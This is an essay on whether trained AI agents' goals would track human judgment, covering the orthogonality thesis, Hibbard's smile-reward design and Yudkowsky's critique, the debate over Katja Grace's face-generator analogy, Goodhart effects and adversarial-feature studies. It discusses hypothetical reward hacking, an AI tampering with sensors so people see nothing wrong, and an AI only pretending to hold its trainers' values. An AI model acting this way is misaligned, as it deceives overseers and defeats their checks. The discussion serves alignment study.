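# Whether a general AI agent's objectives would be anchored to human perception and values

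## What it means for an objective to be anchored to human judgment

An objective is anchored to human judgment when its fulfillment depends on what people perceive, judge or prefer. A commission to paint a good likeness of someone's grandmother is anchored, because the painter has failed if the family doesn't recognize her, even if the portrait's measurements are accurate. An order for ten tonnes of gravel is unanchored, because a scale can show whether it has been filled, regardless of the customer's opinion. People have always given each other both kinds of task, and they now give both to artificial intelligence.

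The distinction matters most for agents. An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to bring about some outcome, and a general agent can do this across a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not prepare it for. Whether a given machine has goals is a tricky question. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, settles for an informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream wherever it starts, then making ice cream is one of its goals.

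Engineers mostly choose a success criterion, the rule by which training or evaluation scores the agent's behavior, rather than writing such goals in by hand. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal parameters until the scores rise. The trained agent's learned objective is the goal it in fact pursues, which may differ from the success criterion. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make much the same distinction between a "mesa-objective" and a "base objective", and observe that programmers specify only the base objective. They add that a trained system need not have a learned objective in their strict sense, which requires an internal search for options that score well. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, without searching for anything itself.

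An objective is not anchored to human judgment just because a human chose it. A collector has human reasons for telling an AI to keep a diamond in a vault, but whether the goal is met depends on where the diamond is, not on where anyone thinks it is.

### Faces and diamonds

Philosophers call a property response-dependent if a thing has it because of how observers respond to that thing. *Response-Dependence*, David Yates's 2008 survey of the literature, compares the claim that a thing is square if and only if it looks square to normal people in normal conditions with the same claim about red. Even if both claims are true, they differ in what the philosopher Crispin Wright calls the order of determination. People who judge that a tile is square are detecting a shape it already had, whereas their judgments that it is red can be thought of as determining what counts as red. The Internet Encyclopedia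 of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* traces this puzzle to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love exactly the pious acts but disagree about whether the acts are pious because the gods love them or the gods love them because they are pious.

Both statements about the tile have the same form:

*x* is F if and only if (if conditions C obtain, then observers S are disposed to respond to *x* in way R).

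One popular test is to fill in C and S with independent detail, such as good light, a clear view and statistically normal eyesight, and then ask whether the sentence can be known to be true without checking. "Looks like a face to people" passes because we can know without checking that if ordinary viewers in good light see a face in a drawing, the drawing looks like a face to people.

"The diamond is still in the vault" fails the test. The example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an AI running a vault's security while the owners watch through a camera. "The diamond is in the vault if and only if attentive owners with a clear picture judge that it is" may hold on most nights, but a thief who leaves a good replica makes it false. Specifying owners "in whatever conditions it takes to judge correctly" would make the sentence true again,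 but the same wording works for any fact, including facts about squareness, so it shows nothing about the diamond. Proponents of the test therefore rule it out.

### The score, the concepts and the goal

Human judgment can anchor the score an agent receives, the concepts it uses to describe the world, or the goals it ends up with. Suppose a city tells an agent to keep the air clean and gives it control of traffic signals and factory permits.

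The city has to pick a success criterion. If it used particle monitors on rooftops, the score would be unanchored, because a monitor gives the same reading whether or not anybody minds the air. It could instead phone a few hundred residents every evening and ask whether the air was clean that day, which would make the score about as anchored as a score can be.

An agent trained on that score needs some internal category that separates days that will score well from days that won't, and the residents' concept of clean air is only one of several that would work. If soot and sulfur caused nearly every complaint during training, "low in soot and sulfur" predicts what residents say in the phone calls almost as well as "smells and looks clean to the people here". If a brewery then opened and filled one district with a harmless stench of malt, residents would tell the callers that the air was foul,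 but the agent would still classify the day as clean. The agent's concept would not be anchored to the residents' judgment, even though the score was.

Now give the agent the residents' concept exactly, brewery included, so that it forecasts each evening's calls to within a point. That is a fact about what the agent can represent, and what it pursues is a further matter. Throughout training, the surest route to a good evening was to clear cars off the ring road, and training could have left the agent pursuing empty roads. One day wildfire smoke drifts in from the hills. The agent predicts, correctly, that nine residents in ten will call the air filthy. It does nothing about it, because the roads are already empty. (How often real training leaves a gap between score and goal is a question for experiments.)

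An agent's objective can also be anchored to human judgment when its scoring is not. An agent scored only on rooftop monitors, but with most of its knowledge drawn from human writing, might come to aim for air that residents like. Whether human judgment anchors an agent's scoring, concepts or objective is therefore weak evidence about the other two. For example, a network that sorts pictures of faces as people do has something close to the human concept of a face, but it may have no objective that involves faces.

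### Actual verdicts and informed ones

The evening phone calls also leave open whether the objective is anchored to the verdicts people actually give or to the verdicts they would give if fully informed. Carbon monoxide has no smell. If the agent sends traffic past a badly ventilated underpass and the gas builds up there, the people who live nearby will keep telling the callers that the air is clean, though they would answer differently if they knew. That day is a success under an objective anchored to their actual verdicts but a failure under one anchored to their fully informed verdicts. The same distinction applies to the vault, where Christiano and colleagues worry about facts that do not show on camera but would change the owners' evaluation if the owners learned them.

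An objective anchored to human judgment needs a standard for good judgment, since hardly anyone would count whatever people happen to say as correct. Even for color, Wright's account relies on people's best judgments, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The observer must be attentive, have normal vision, understand the color concept in question, and see the surface in full view and good light. But if the judges know everything relevant and never make mistakes, their verdict about the vault is simply the diamond's location under another name, which is the whatever-it-takes clause again. People then contribute only the reason for caring about the diamond. Clean air is at least partly different, because even a resident who knows all the chemistry still has to decide how much malt is too much.

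It is not obvious how to find out what that decision is. Wright's account of color faces what the Encyclopedia calls the chameleon problem. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. Judging its color properly requires turning on the light, but the chameleon turns green in the light. Similarly, a resident made to read the whole toxicology literature before answering may come to prefer different things, and it is at least debatable whether they would then speak for the person they were before.

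People's judgments can also change without new information. Yates considers a surgical swap of everyone's red and green sensations. On the simple response-dependent definition, grass would become red overnight, even though the grass itself hadn't changed. Yates is willing to accept this for color but is less sure about moral value, where the parallel case is a population that wakes up approving of cruelty to animals. This is a practical problem for an agent with an anchored objective. If the objective follows whatever verdicts people give at the time, the agent can succeed either by cleaning the air or by altering the people who judge it.

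The standard repair is to tie the definition to people as they are now. This blocks the second route, but it makes present attitudes the permanent standard. Yates recounts an objection by the philosopher Peter Railton, who imagines a future in which humans reproduce by cloning and no longer attach moral weight to biological kinship. The repaired definition implies that these people have gone numb to the value of kinship, which Railton thinks misdescribes some kinds of moral change. No definition based on what people judge seems to avoid both problems, and a designer who wants an anchored objective has to choose whose judgments count, how well informed those people must be, and what point in time to use.

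### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that we should not count on an intelligent machine coming to share human values, even if it is clever enough to notice what people value. He borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Pulp science-fiction covers used to show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if her attractiveness were a feature that any creature would detect. Her attractiveness is a response in human observers, and a giant insect has no particular reason to share it.

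Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". So a superintelligent agent could aim to count the grains of sand on a beach or make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

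Armstrong concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false", and defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that denying this requires a very strong claim. If no highly capable system could have some goal G, such as making paperclips, then a human society that badly wanted to design an efficient machine with goal G would have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources.

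Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *Orthogonality Thesis*. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same planning.

These arguments establish that unanchored goals are possible, not that they are likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal might be hard in practice. Armstrong thinks the thesis serves people who build AI mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also restates the thesis in terms of what intelligence does not guarantee.

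Readers have often taken the orthogonality thesis to claim more than it does. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for sliding from "an unfriendly AI could exist" to "intelligence tells us nothing about motives" and on to "AI will almost certainly be unfriendly". The criticism seems right. The space of possible minds may be vast, but developers do not draw from it at random, and nearly all of them would prefer a machine that people can live with. The thesis allows for highly intelligent agents with anchored goals as well as for paperclip makers, and which kind developers get depends on how they train it.

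### Agents with purposes of their own

Some critics think the thesis fails even as a claim about what is possible. Dan Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the only true agents we know are organisms, systems that produce and maintain themselves, and that the one final goal of such a system is its own existence. Assigning it an arbitrary final goal would then be an almost meaningless idea. In his view, a machine that does not maintain itself has only its programmers' goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that intelligence evolved to serve needs and so has values built in from the start.

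Other critics argue that an agent that learns a great deal may end up with a slightly different goal, because it represents the goal in its own signs, and their meaning depends on everything else it knows. *Fully autonomous AI* (2020) similarly concludes that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, add that humans reflect on and revise their goals, and ask what would stop a general intelligence from doing the same.

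Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answers that being able to revise a goal is different from having a motive to. An agent that wants only paperclips may understand ethics better than any philosopher and know that it could adopt another goal. But changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so its current goal gives it no reason to change. Dung argues that to refute the thesis, a critic must show that certain problem-solving abilities require certain final goals. Current practice gives some reason to doubt that they do. Developers can train systems to excel at almost any reward they specify, including badly specified ones. Some game-playing agents, for example, have learned to circle indefinitely, collecting points without playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could also produce competence across a wide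 range of real-world tasks. If it could not, an agent with that competence would be somewhat limited in the goals it could have.

The point about signs also has an answer. A child who wants a glass of water still wants the same drink after learning chemistry, even though the child's idea of water is much richer. This answer is weaker when new knowledge splits the old category, as it might with "clean air".

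Bruiger's point about organisms may be right about how to use the word "agent", but a machine that passes Armstrong's ice-cream test will make ice cream whether or not it has a stake in its own survival. Even if Bruiger is right about more than the word, an agent whose only final goal is to go on existing has a goal that nobody assigned to it, and its success does not depend on what people think.

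## What recognizing and generating faces shows about learning values

Since unanchored goals are possible, a developer who wants an anchored one has to build it in. An obvious way is to let the machine learn from examples of how people respond to things. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether this would work, and much of the argument has been about faces.

### Rewarding a machine for making people happy

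The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed a design with two steps. Engineers would first train relatively simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the finished recognizer into a far more intelligent machine as its innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce the machine's behavior and unhappiness would discourage it. (Companies now train chatbots with something similar, a reward model that predicts human ratings and supplies the score.)

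In Hibbard's slides for the proposal, *What is This Thing Called Love?*, the machine would value people individually, as a mother values every child, and leave them alone when they wanted that. It would not use average happiness as its measure, because it could then raise the average by killing unhappy people.

In 2003 Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that a euphoria drug would satisfy this design, as would quintillions of "tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He argued that the machine would appear to work well until it had the physical means to replace people with dolls. Hibbard (2003) replied that this describes a reflex, not an intelligence. An intelligent machine would use a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions, and that model would connect happiness with family life, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness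 and drug addiction. He compared this to a baby's love for its mother, which begins with warmth and milk and grows into something much richer. He also said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that his own model of the world gave him no reason to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

Nothing in the design guarantees that a machine would develop the way this account says a person does. A good model of the world would let the machine predict that friends and freedom make people smile, but also which dolls set off the recognizer. If dolls set it off with less effort than friends do, better prediction would lead the machine to dolls. Hibbard doesn't want the tape recording, because he cares about his wife as well as the sound, and a designer would have to build an equivalent concern into the machine.

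Yudkowsky later asked, in a draft chapter on AI for a book about global catastrophic risks, whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006) answered on the same mailing list that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any living person, and that drawings of smileys would certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself, because the scenario needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

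### Telling two things apart and deciding which one counts

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky responds that a computer can trivially tell two pictures apart by checking whether all their pixels match. Deciding which pictures count as smiles is a different kind of problem, because a picture of 65,536 pixels does not come with an extra bit that marks it as a smile.

He imagines a training set with three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Later the machine becomes superintelligent and encounters a fourth smile, galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. One rule would count only the human smile as positive, and another would count the molecular smileys too. Both rules classify the training set perfectly. So a machine with excellent perception could distinguish a smiley from a face and still count both as smiles, much as a museum visitor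 knows the Mona Lisa is made of paint and still says she is smiling.

This answers the charge of contradiction. In Hibbard's design, the engineers finish the recognizer before the superintelligence exists. The superintelligence may know that a molecular smiley is not a person, but its reward still comes from the recognizer, and nothing in the design makes the recognizer use that knowledge.

Yudkowsky retells a story, which he could never trace to a source, to show how a recognizer could go wrong unnoticed. Army researchers have 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a network on half of each set, and it sorts the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.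 Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. That may be true, but the error in the story came from the photographs, and testing on the second hundred didn't reveal it because they had the same flaw as the first.

Yudkowsky also argues from counting. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures of that size, and 2^(2^65,536) ways of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles. Any training set that people could ever assemble would fit a vast number of those divisions. The learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules to others that fit the examples equally well, determines which one it learns.

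The arithmetic is correct, but it applies just as much to a child learning the word "dog", and children manage. What matters is whether a network's biases are close enough to ours, which is a question for experiments on what image classifiers learn. Yudkowsky's own comparison suggests that he expected too little of networks. He likened Hibbard's hope to programming a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing games, an idea he thought history had refuted. DeepMind's program AlphaGo later included a network that had improved by playing Go against itself. With no search at all, that network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. (The full AlphaGo did search, and was stronger for it.)

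A better argument in the same essay concerns cases that nobody had in mind when labeling the examples. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with catastrophic brain damage, and people disagreed bitterly over whether switching off her life support would be murder. Yudkowsky points out that a network could be trained on any number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece without learning the answer. No one in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that make her case hard would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures.

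Suppose the recognizer agreed with Hibbard about every possible facial expression. Yudkowsky thinks the machine would behave well as long as pleasing people was its only means of producing smiles. Once it had better means, he thinks, it would wire human faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. The error in this case would be treating smiles as valuable in themselves, since the recognizer identifies them correctly.

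By then Hibbard had changed the design. In a version he published in 2004, one set of learning processes keeps relearning how to recognize humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the humans it currently recognizes agree with it. A second set learns how to act, and is rewarded for human happiness as currently recognized. This design would cope better with a changing world than a recognizer fixed at the start. Yudkowsky replies that the machine would now mass-produce whatever its concepts counted as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" Yudkowsky seems right about the weak point, which is that the machine itself learns who counts as a human judge.

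### Noses and boredom

Yudkowsky's worry about smiles is part of a wider claim that human value is fragile, meaning that one missing component would ruin the whole future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith collects examples in one of his essays on "otherness and control". A machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might spend eternity replaying a single perfect experience. One that lacked only the value people place on contact with reality might put everybody into a convincing simulation. One that lacked only a concern for consciousness might fill the universe with flourishing that nobody feels.

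The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks "fragile" is an odd word for this. The examples show that value does badly when somebody sets one of its components to zero, and they say little about smaller errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face at all. But networks trained to imitate faces don't leave out noses. Grace looked at This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated portraits, and found almost nobody on it who was blatantly misshapen. (She did once see someone whose face was neon green goo.)

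The site used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator distinguishes those pictures from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes, while also improving the discriminator. Nobody has to specify that a face has a nose, because the discriminator could easily detect generated faces without one.

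Grace suggests that leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they try to write down human values from memory, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She guesses that in 2009, when Yudkowsky published his argument, writing values down seemed closer to the plan for giving them to an AI, and that people then remembered his conclusion without revising it for deep learning.

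She also argues that an AI's values need not match anyone's exactly. People would probably still disagree somewhat however long they reflected, and even one person might arrive at different values depending on chance events. So human values cover a range, and a future run by an AI with values in that range would be no worse in expectation than one run by other people. People also learn much of what they value from examples. If an AI does the same, its errors might be about as large as the differences between people, and more data could make them smaller. Grace makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the values its trainers want, which is a problem with what the system cares about, not with what it can learn.

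She then challenges readers to say what values could be close enough to ours for training to produce them, yet still be utterly disastrous. She wonders whether the fear is of an AI that values satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy, or one that sees how little people change things and so crushes every attempt at improvement.

### Good judges and cheap mistakes

Ronny Fernandez, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from general AI at 60 or 70 percent, perhaps higher, thought this was the best part of Grace's case. But he argued that people can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a human face, and are much worse at judging whether a plan, or a whole future, is good. Some futures that look wonderful to us will be awful, and a network trained on our judgments will learn to rate them highly.

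One commenter on Grace's post objected that people sometimes misjudge faces. That is true, but Fernandez's point requires only a large gap between judging faces and judging what makes a good world, and people agree far more about faces. Practice doesn't fully explain the gap, because whether something looks like a face depends on how people respond to it, while whether something poisons a river does not.

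Fernandez did see a way to build caution into the training. People would score descriptions of possible worlds, giving a high score only if they were confident that a world was good, and a low score if they thought it was bad, were unsure, or disagreed with each other. He said he would feel pretty happy if a network learned that scoring rule as well as networks have learned faces. The researcher Ege Erdil doubted this would work. He argued that a person would need a very long time to judge even one world properly. Worse, an AI could find proposals that people would confidently misjudge, and giving low scores to doubtful cases would not guard against those.

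Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace, who he had heard put the risk at about 8 percent, but not because of her arguments. His main objection was that rare mistakes matter far more for an agent than for a portrait generator. He guessed that one or two in every million portraits from the website would look very unrealistic. That hardly matters, because the engineers can learn from those failures and fix the generator. But when an agent's single worst decision could be a catastrophe, its makers don't get a second try, and good average performance doesn't limit how bad that decision might be.

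He pointed to a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which tried to stop a language model from writing story continuations in which someone gets hurt. The researchers could filter out nearly all of these continuations, but could not reach the very high reliability they wanted. Fernandez answered that an error rate of one in a million would still be wonderful news for someone who had expected most superintelligences to aim at a worthless future. Erdil replied that people will run many such systems on many decisions.

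A low error rate is less reassuring if the agent searches for the option with the highest score, because it may then encounter errors far more often than that rate suggests.

### Sampling and maximizing

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, replied briefly to Grace's argument about faces that he would be interested when the image an AI rates as most face-like looked human. To find such an image, a programmer takes a network that scores pictures by how much they resemble faces, then repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the score. In a longer reply to Grace, the AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein made the same point. They said that networks can produce good samples of faces, but that the picture a discriminator scores highest is not a face.

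Several commenters thought that this missed how face generators work. A generator doesn't look for the most face-like image. It draws one at random from the range of pictures that resemble its training photographs. One commenter set all of a generator's random inputs to zero, which gives the point where they are most probable, and got a perfectly normal face. Newer diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps, can combine a network that has learned what realistic pictures are like with another that checks whether a picture fits the request. Roughly, they sample from

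p(x | face) ∝ p(x) · p(face | x),

where p(x) is how probable picture x is among realistic pictures and p(face | x) is the checker's estimate that x shows a face. A weird smear may fool the checker, but its p(x) is so small that it almost never comes up. The search that Soares had in mind throws away p(x) and maximizes the other factor alone.

A commenter on Soares's side agreed with all this but denied that it helped. The commenter argued that people want an agent to bring about outcomes that score well, which requires a way of scoring outcomes that stays reliable under a hard search for the highest score. In the commenter's writing example, the most probable essay under a language model is something like one word repeated over and over. Getting a really good essay requires the ability to recognize one, and producing many typical essays doesn't replace that ability.

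A small calculation connects this dispute to Erdil's one bad portrait in a million. Suppose 999,999 of every million pictures from a generator are decent faces, which a scoring network rates between 0.90 and 0.99, and the remaining one is green goo that the network happens to rate at 0.999. Someone who draws one picture gets the goo once in a million tries. Someone who draws a thousand and keeps the one with the highest score gets it about once in a thousand. With a million draws the chance is about 63 percent, and with ten million it is above 99.99 percent. The generator and the scoring network are the same throughout, and only the amount of searching has changed. (If the network rated the goo at 0.2, more searching would get rid of it. The dangerous errors are those where the score is too high.)

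The commenter who had defended Grace's analogy most persistently thought an agent could plan the way a diffusion model draws, by sampling from realistic plans that are probably good. The commenter saw the danger as a strong generator paired with a weak judge, as when a request for a picture of a happy person returns a picture of a corpse. The proposed remedy was to improve the two networks together.

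The critic answered that the method gets its safety by staying close to what is typical. This does little harm with faces, because faces are typical in pictures. But the critic predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get from a diffusion model trained on every sort of image except those with faces, and then steered with a face classifier. People will want powerful agents partly for things nobody has done before, and the plans for those are untypical almost by definition. Grace's defender replied that a planner can retrain on its own simulated results and so come to rate new things as plausible, as people do. The same commenter also observed that turning up the judge's influence in existing diffusion planners produces plans that score higher but are less and less realistic, which looks like the trade-off the critic described.

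Other commenters doubted that maximizing is the right test. An image tuned to excite one person's face-detecting brain cells as strongly as possible would probably be grotesque too, but that wouldn't show that the person doesn't know what a face is. People also don't search for such extremes. A man who wants a good relationship, for example, doesn't look for whatever would most strongly trigger his concept of one. This argument seems correct but limited. An agent can do well with a concept that would fail under an extreme search, as long as neither the agent nor its training carries out that search. Whether that condition holds depends on how developers build the agent, and we can learn little about that from pictures of faces.

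### Small errors everywhere and a large error somewhere

Carlsmith says readers easily conclude from Yudkowsky that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong goal tends to lead to horrible outcomes. Jenner and Treutlein pointed out that this is false on one natural meaning of "slightly", as a short argument shows.

Let U(s) be how good an outcome s really is, and let U'(s) be the score an agent gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than some small amount ε, so that |U(s) − U'(s)| ≤ ε for every outcome the agent could bring about. Let a be the outcome that is really best, and let b be the one the agent chooses because it has the highest score. Then:

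- U(b) ≥ U'(b) − ε, because the score of b is off by at most ε.
- U'(b) ≥ U'(a), because the agent chose b over a.
- U'(a) ≥ U(a) − ε, because the score of a is also off by at most ε.

Together, these give U(b) ≥ U(a) − 2ε. If the best outcome is worth 100 and no score is off by more than 1, the agent's choice is worth at least 98. The loss reaches 2 only if the agent underrates the best outcome and overrates its choice by a full point each. The bound holds however many outcomes there are and however cleverly the agent searches through them. It also holds when the agent chooses between gambles, since averaging over outcomes can't make the gap between U and U' larger than ε.

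So Grace is right that even an extreme optimizer can have imperfect values without causing disaster. The problem is the phrase "for every outcome". Suppose a machine built to Hibbard's plan can do three things for a town, and its recognizer is exactly right about two of them.

| Outcome | Real value U | Score U' |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the town as it is | 50 | 50 |
| Build a clinic | 70 | 70 |
| Fix every face in a permanent smile | −100 | 99 |

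The machine fixes the faces, which leaves the town 170 points worse off than the clinic would have. The inequality still holds, but ε is now 199, so it only shows that the loss is at most 398.

Ordinary testing might never reveal the problem. If the third outcome made up one in every hundred thousand test cases, the average error would be about 0.002 points, and if it never came up, the measured error would be zero. This is also an answer to Grace's challenge. The values in the table are close to ours by any measure available in training, because they agree with ours on practically every case anyone has seen, but they would be disastrous in a machine that can bring about the third outcome.

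Jenner and Treutlein expect real errors to show up in unusual situations. In their example, an AI tampers with all the sensors so that things look fine to the people watching. A score learned from human approval could be right in nearly every normal situation and still rate this tampering highly. The differences between people that Grace mentions seemed harmless to them, since practically everyone would object to the tampering if they knew about it.

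### How far other people's values differ

The differences between people may not be so harmless. Fernandez suggested measuring how far apart two sets of values are by how much worse off you would be, by your own standards, if the other set shaped the entire universe instead of yours. This is the loss that the inequality limits to 2ε. Erdil expected it to be very large even between himself and Fernandez, and Fernandez agreed.

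Carlsmith sets out the reasoning behind such pessimism, which is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. Two standards of value may agree fairly well over a small range of familiar options, but an extreme optimizer searches a far larger range, where the agreement may break down completely. If it does, an outcome's having the highest possible score on the slightly wrong standard is no evidence of how it does on the right one, and we should expect it to be about as good as an outcome picked at random.

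As Carlsmith says, this argument isn't conclusive until somebody explains when and why the agreement breaks down. It can't break down where the ε bound holds. He also notes that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would accept a life inside a perfect simulation, which is one of the futures Yudkowsky regards as worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would agree about nearly everything in daily life with negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share track for many stops and then end up on opposite sides of the map.

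If the argument makes nearly everyone's values disastrous by nearly everyone else's standards, then perhaps it assumes too much. Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining that one agent can rearrange the universe as it likes. People have never needed exactly the same values to live together, because laws, rivals and their own limited strength keep most of them from imposing their values on everyone else. He warns against taking too much comfort from this, since AI might upset the balance of power. Still, the human case suggests that how close an AI's values must be to ours depends partly on how much the AI can do without anyone stopping it.

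Face generators are good evidence that a machine can learn a human category with many parts from examples without leaving out something essential. It was once reasonable to doubt this. There is no obvious reason why values should be an exception just because they are complicated. Anyone who now argues that a machine will fail to learn what people value needs a different reason, such as the judges' mistakes or the lack of relevant examples.

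How much more the analogy supports depends on the agent's job. An agent that tidies houses or answers letters works in conditions much like the face generator's. It has plenty of examples of the job done well, people can judge its work, and mistakes do little harm. It is plausible that most errors in such work will be small and that people will catch most of the larger ones. An agent told to prevent all disease has no past successes to imitate. It would have to search among plans unlike anything in its training, and the people checking those plans might not be able to tell the best one from a catastrophic one.

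## Whether networks learn the features and concepts that humans use

Face generators show that a network can learn a human category from examples. But two learners can agree on every example and still rely on different evidence. The hypothetical air-quality agent, for instance, relied on soot and sulfur, while the residents relied on smell. Image classifiers are a real example, since much of what they rely on is invisible to people.

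### Patterns that people cannot see

Changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice can make an image classifier mistake a frog for a truck. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and for years most treated the mistake as a malfunction, perhaps caused by chance patterns in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers make these mistakes because they have learned patterns that really do predict the right label.

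Their definitions cover the simplest case, in which a classifier sorts pictures into two classes, such as dogs and cats. Let the label y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature f is any rule that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled to average zero over all the pictures. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over all pictures. In other words, the number tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still points the right way after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ from an allowed set Δ(x), such as all the changes too small to see:

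E[inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

Suppose that y · f(x) averages 0.4 for some faint texture in dogs' fur, but an invisible change to the image can move f by 1 in either direction. The texture is 0.4-useful, but an adversary can lower the average to −0.6, so that the texture indicates the wrong animal. Ilyas and colleagues call this a useful, non-robust feature. Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to get labels right, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

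To find out whether photographs contain such features, the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then chose a target class for each training picture, adjusted its pixels slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it to match. A picture that still looked like a frog to people might now be labeled "truck". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger collection.

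| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabeled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabeled, one fixed wrong target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, what people see in a picture is almost useless for predicting its label. Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10, so nearly all of the improvement to 63.3 percent must come from patterns that people can't see. Fixed targets are a harder test. If every training frog is labeled "truck", a network that relied on visible features would call every test frog a truck and score about zero. The network scored 43.7 percent, so the invisible patterns often outweighed visible features that pointed to a different label.

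Different kinds of network also find many of the same invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The better a design learned from them, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network also fooled networks of that design trained on ordinary pictures. The researchers conclude that designers who want networks to rely on what people can see must build that preference into the training.

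### Shortcuts and blind spots

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubted that the invisible patterns should count as features. They built one set of pictures that contained, as nearly as possible, only a classifier's robust features, and another that contained only non-robust ones. On each set, they trained some networks with labels and others without labels, to match two altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove added noise. They then used a simple classifier on top of each network to sort test pictures, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary training pictures.

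On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79.1% of the usual accuracy under every method, while the non-robust features kept only 30.7% under the worst one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the lowest figures were 67.2% and 13.4%. Li and colleagues compare the invisible, non-robust patterns to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that a classifier has learned to associate with a label, and conclude that the patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

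This is encouraging for those who hope broader training will push networks toward human features. But the 2019 result still holds, because classifiers that learn from labels do use these patterns. Other training methods may also have their own shortcuts. Li and colleagues could make adversarial examples for networks trained with each method, but those made for one method rarely fooled networks trained with another.

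In a follow-up, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate two reasons an attack can succeed. They repeated the relabeling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0 percent with random targets and 33.4 percent with fixed ones. The second figure is about ten points below the original result but still well above guessing. They then trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points and checked whether an altered picture changed the copies' answers too. If it did, the alteration probably used a pattern in the data that any such network would learn. If the copies hardly reacted, the alteration had exploited a flaw in one network's weights, which they call an adversarial bug.

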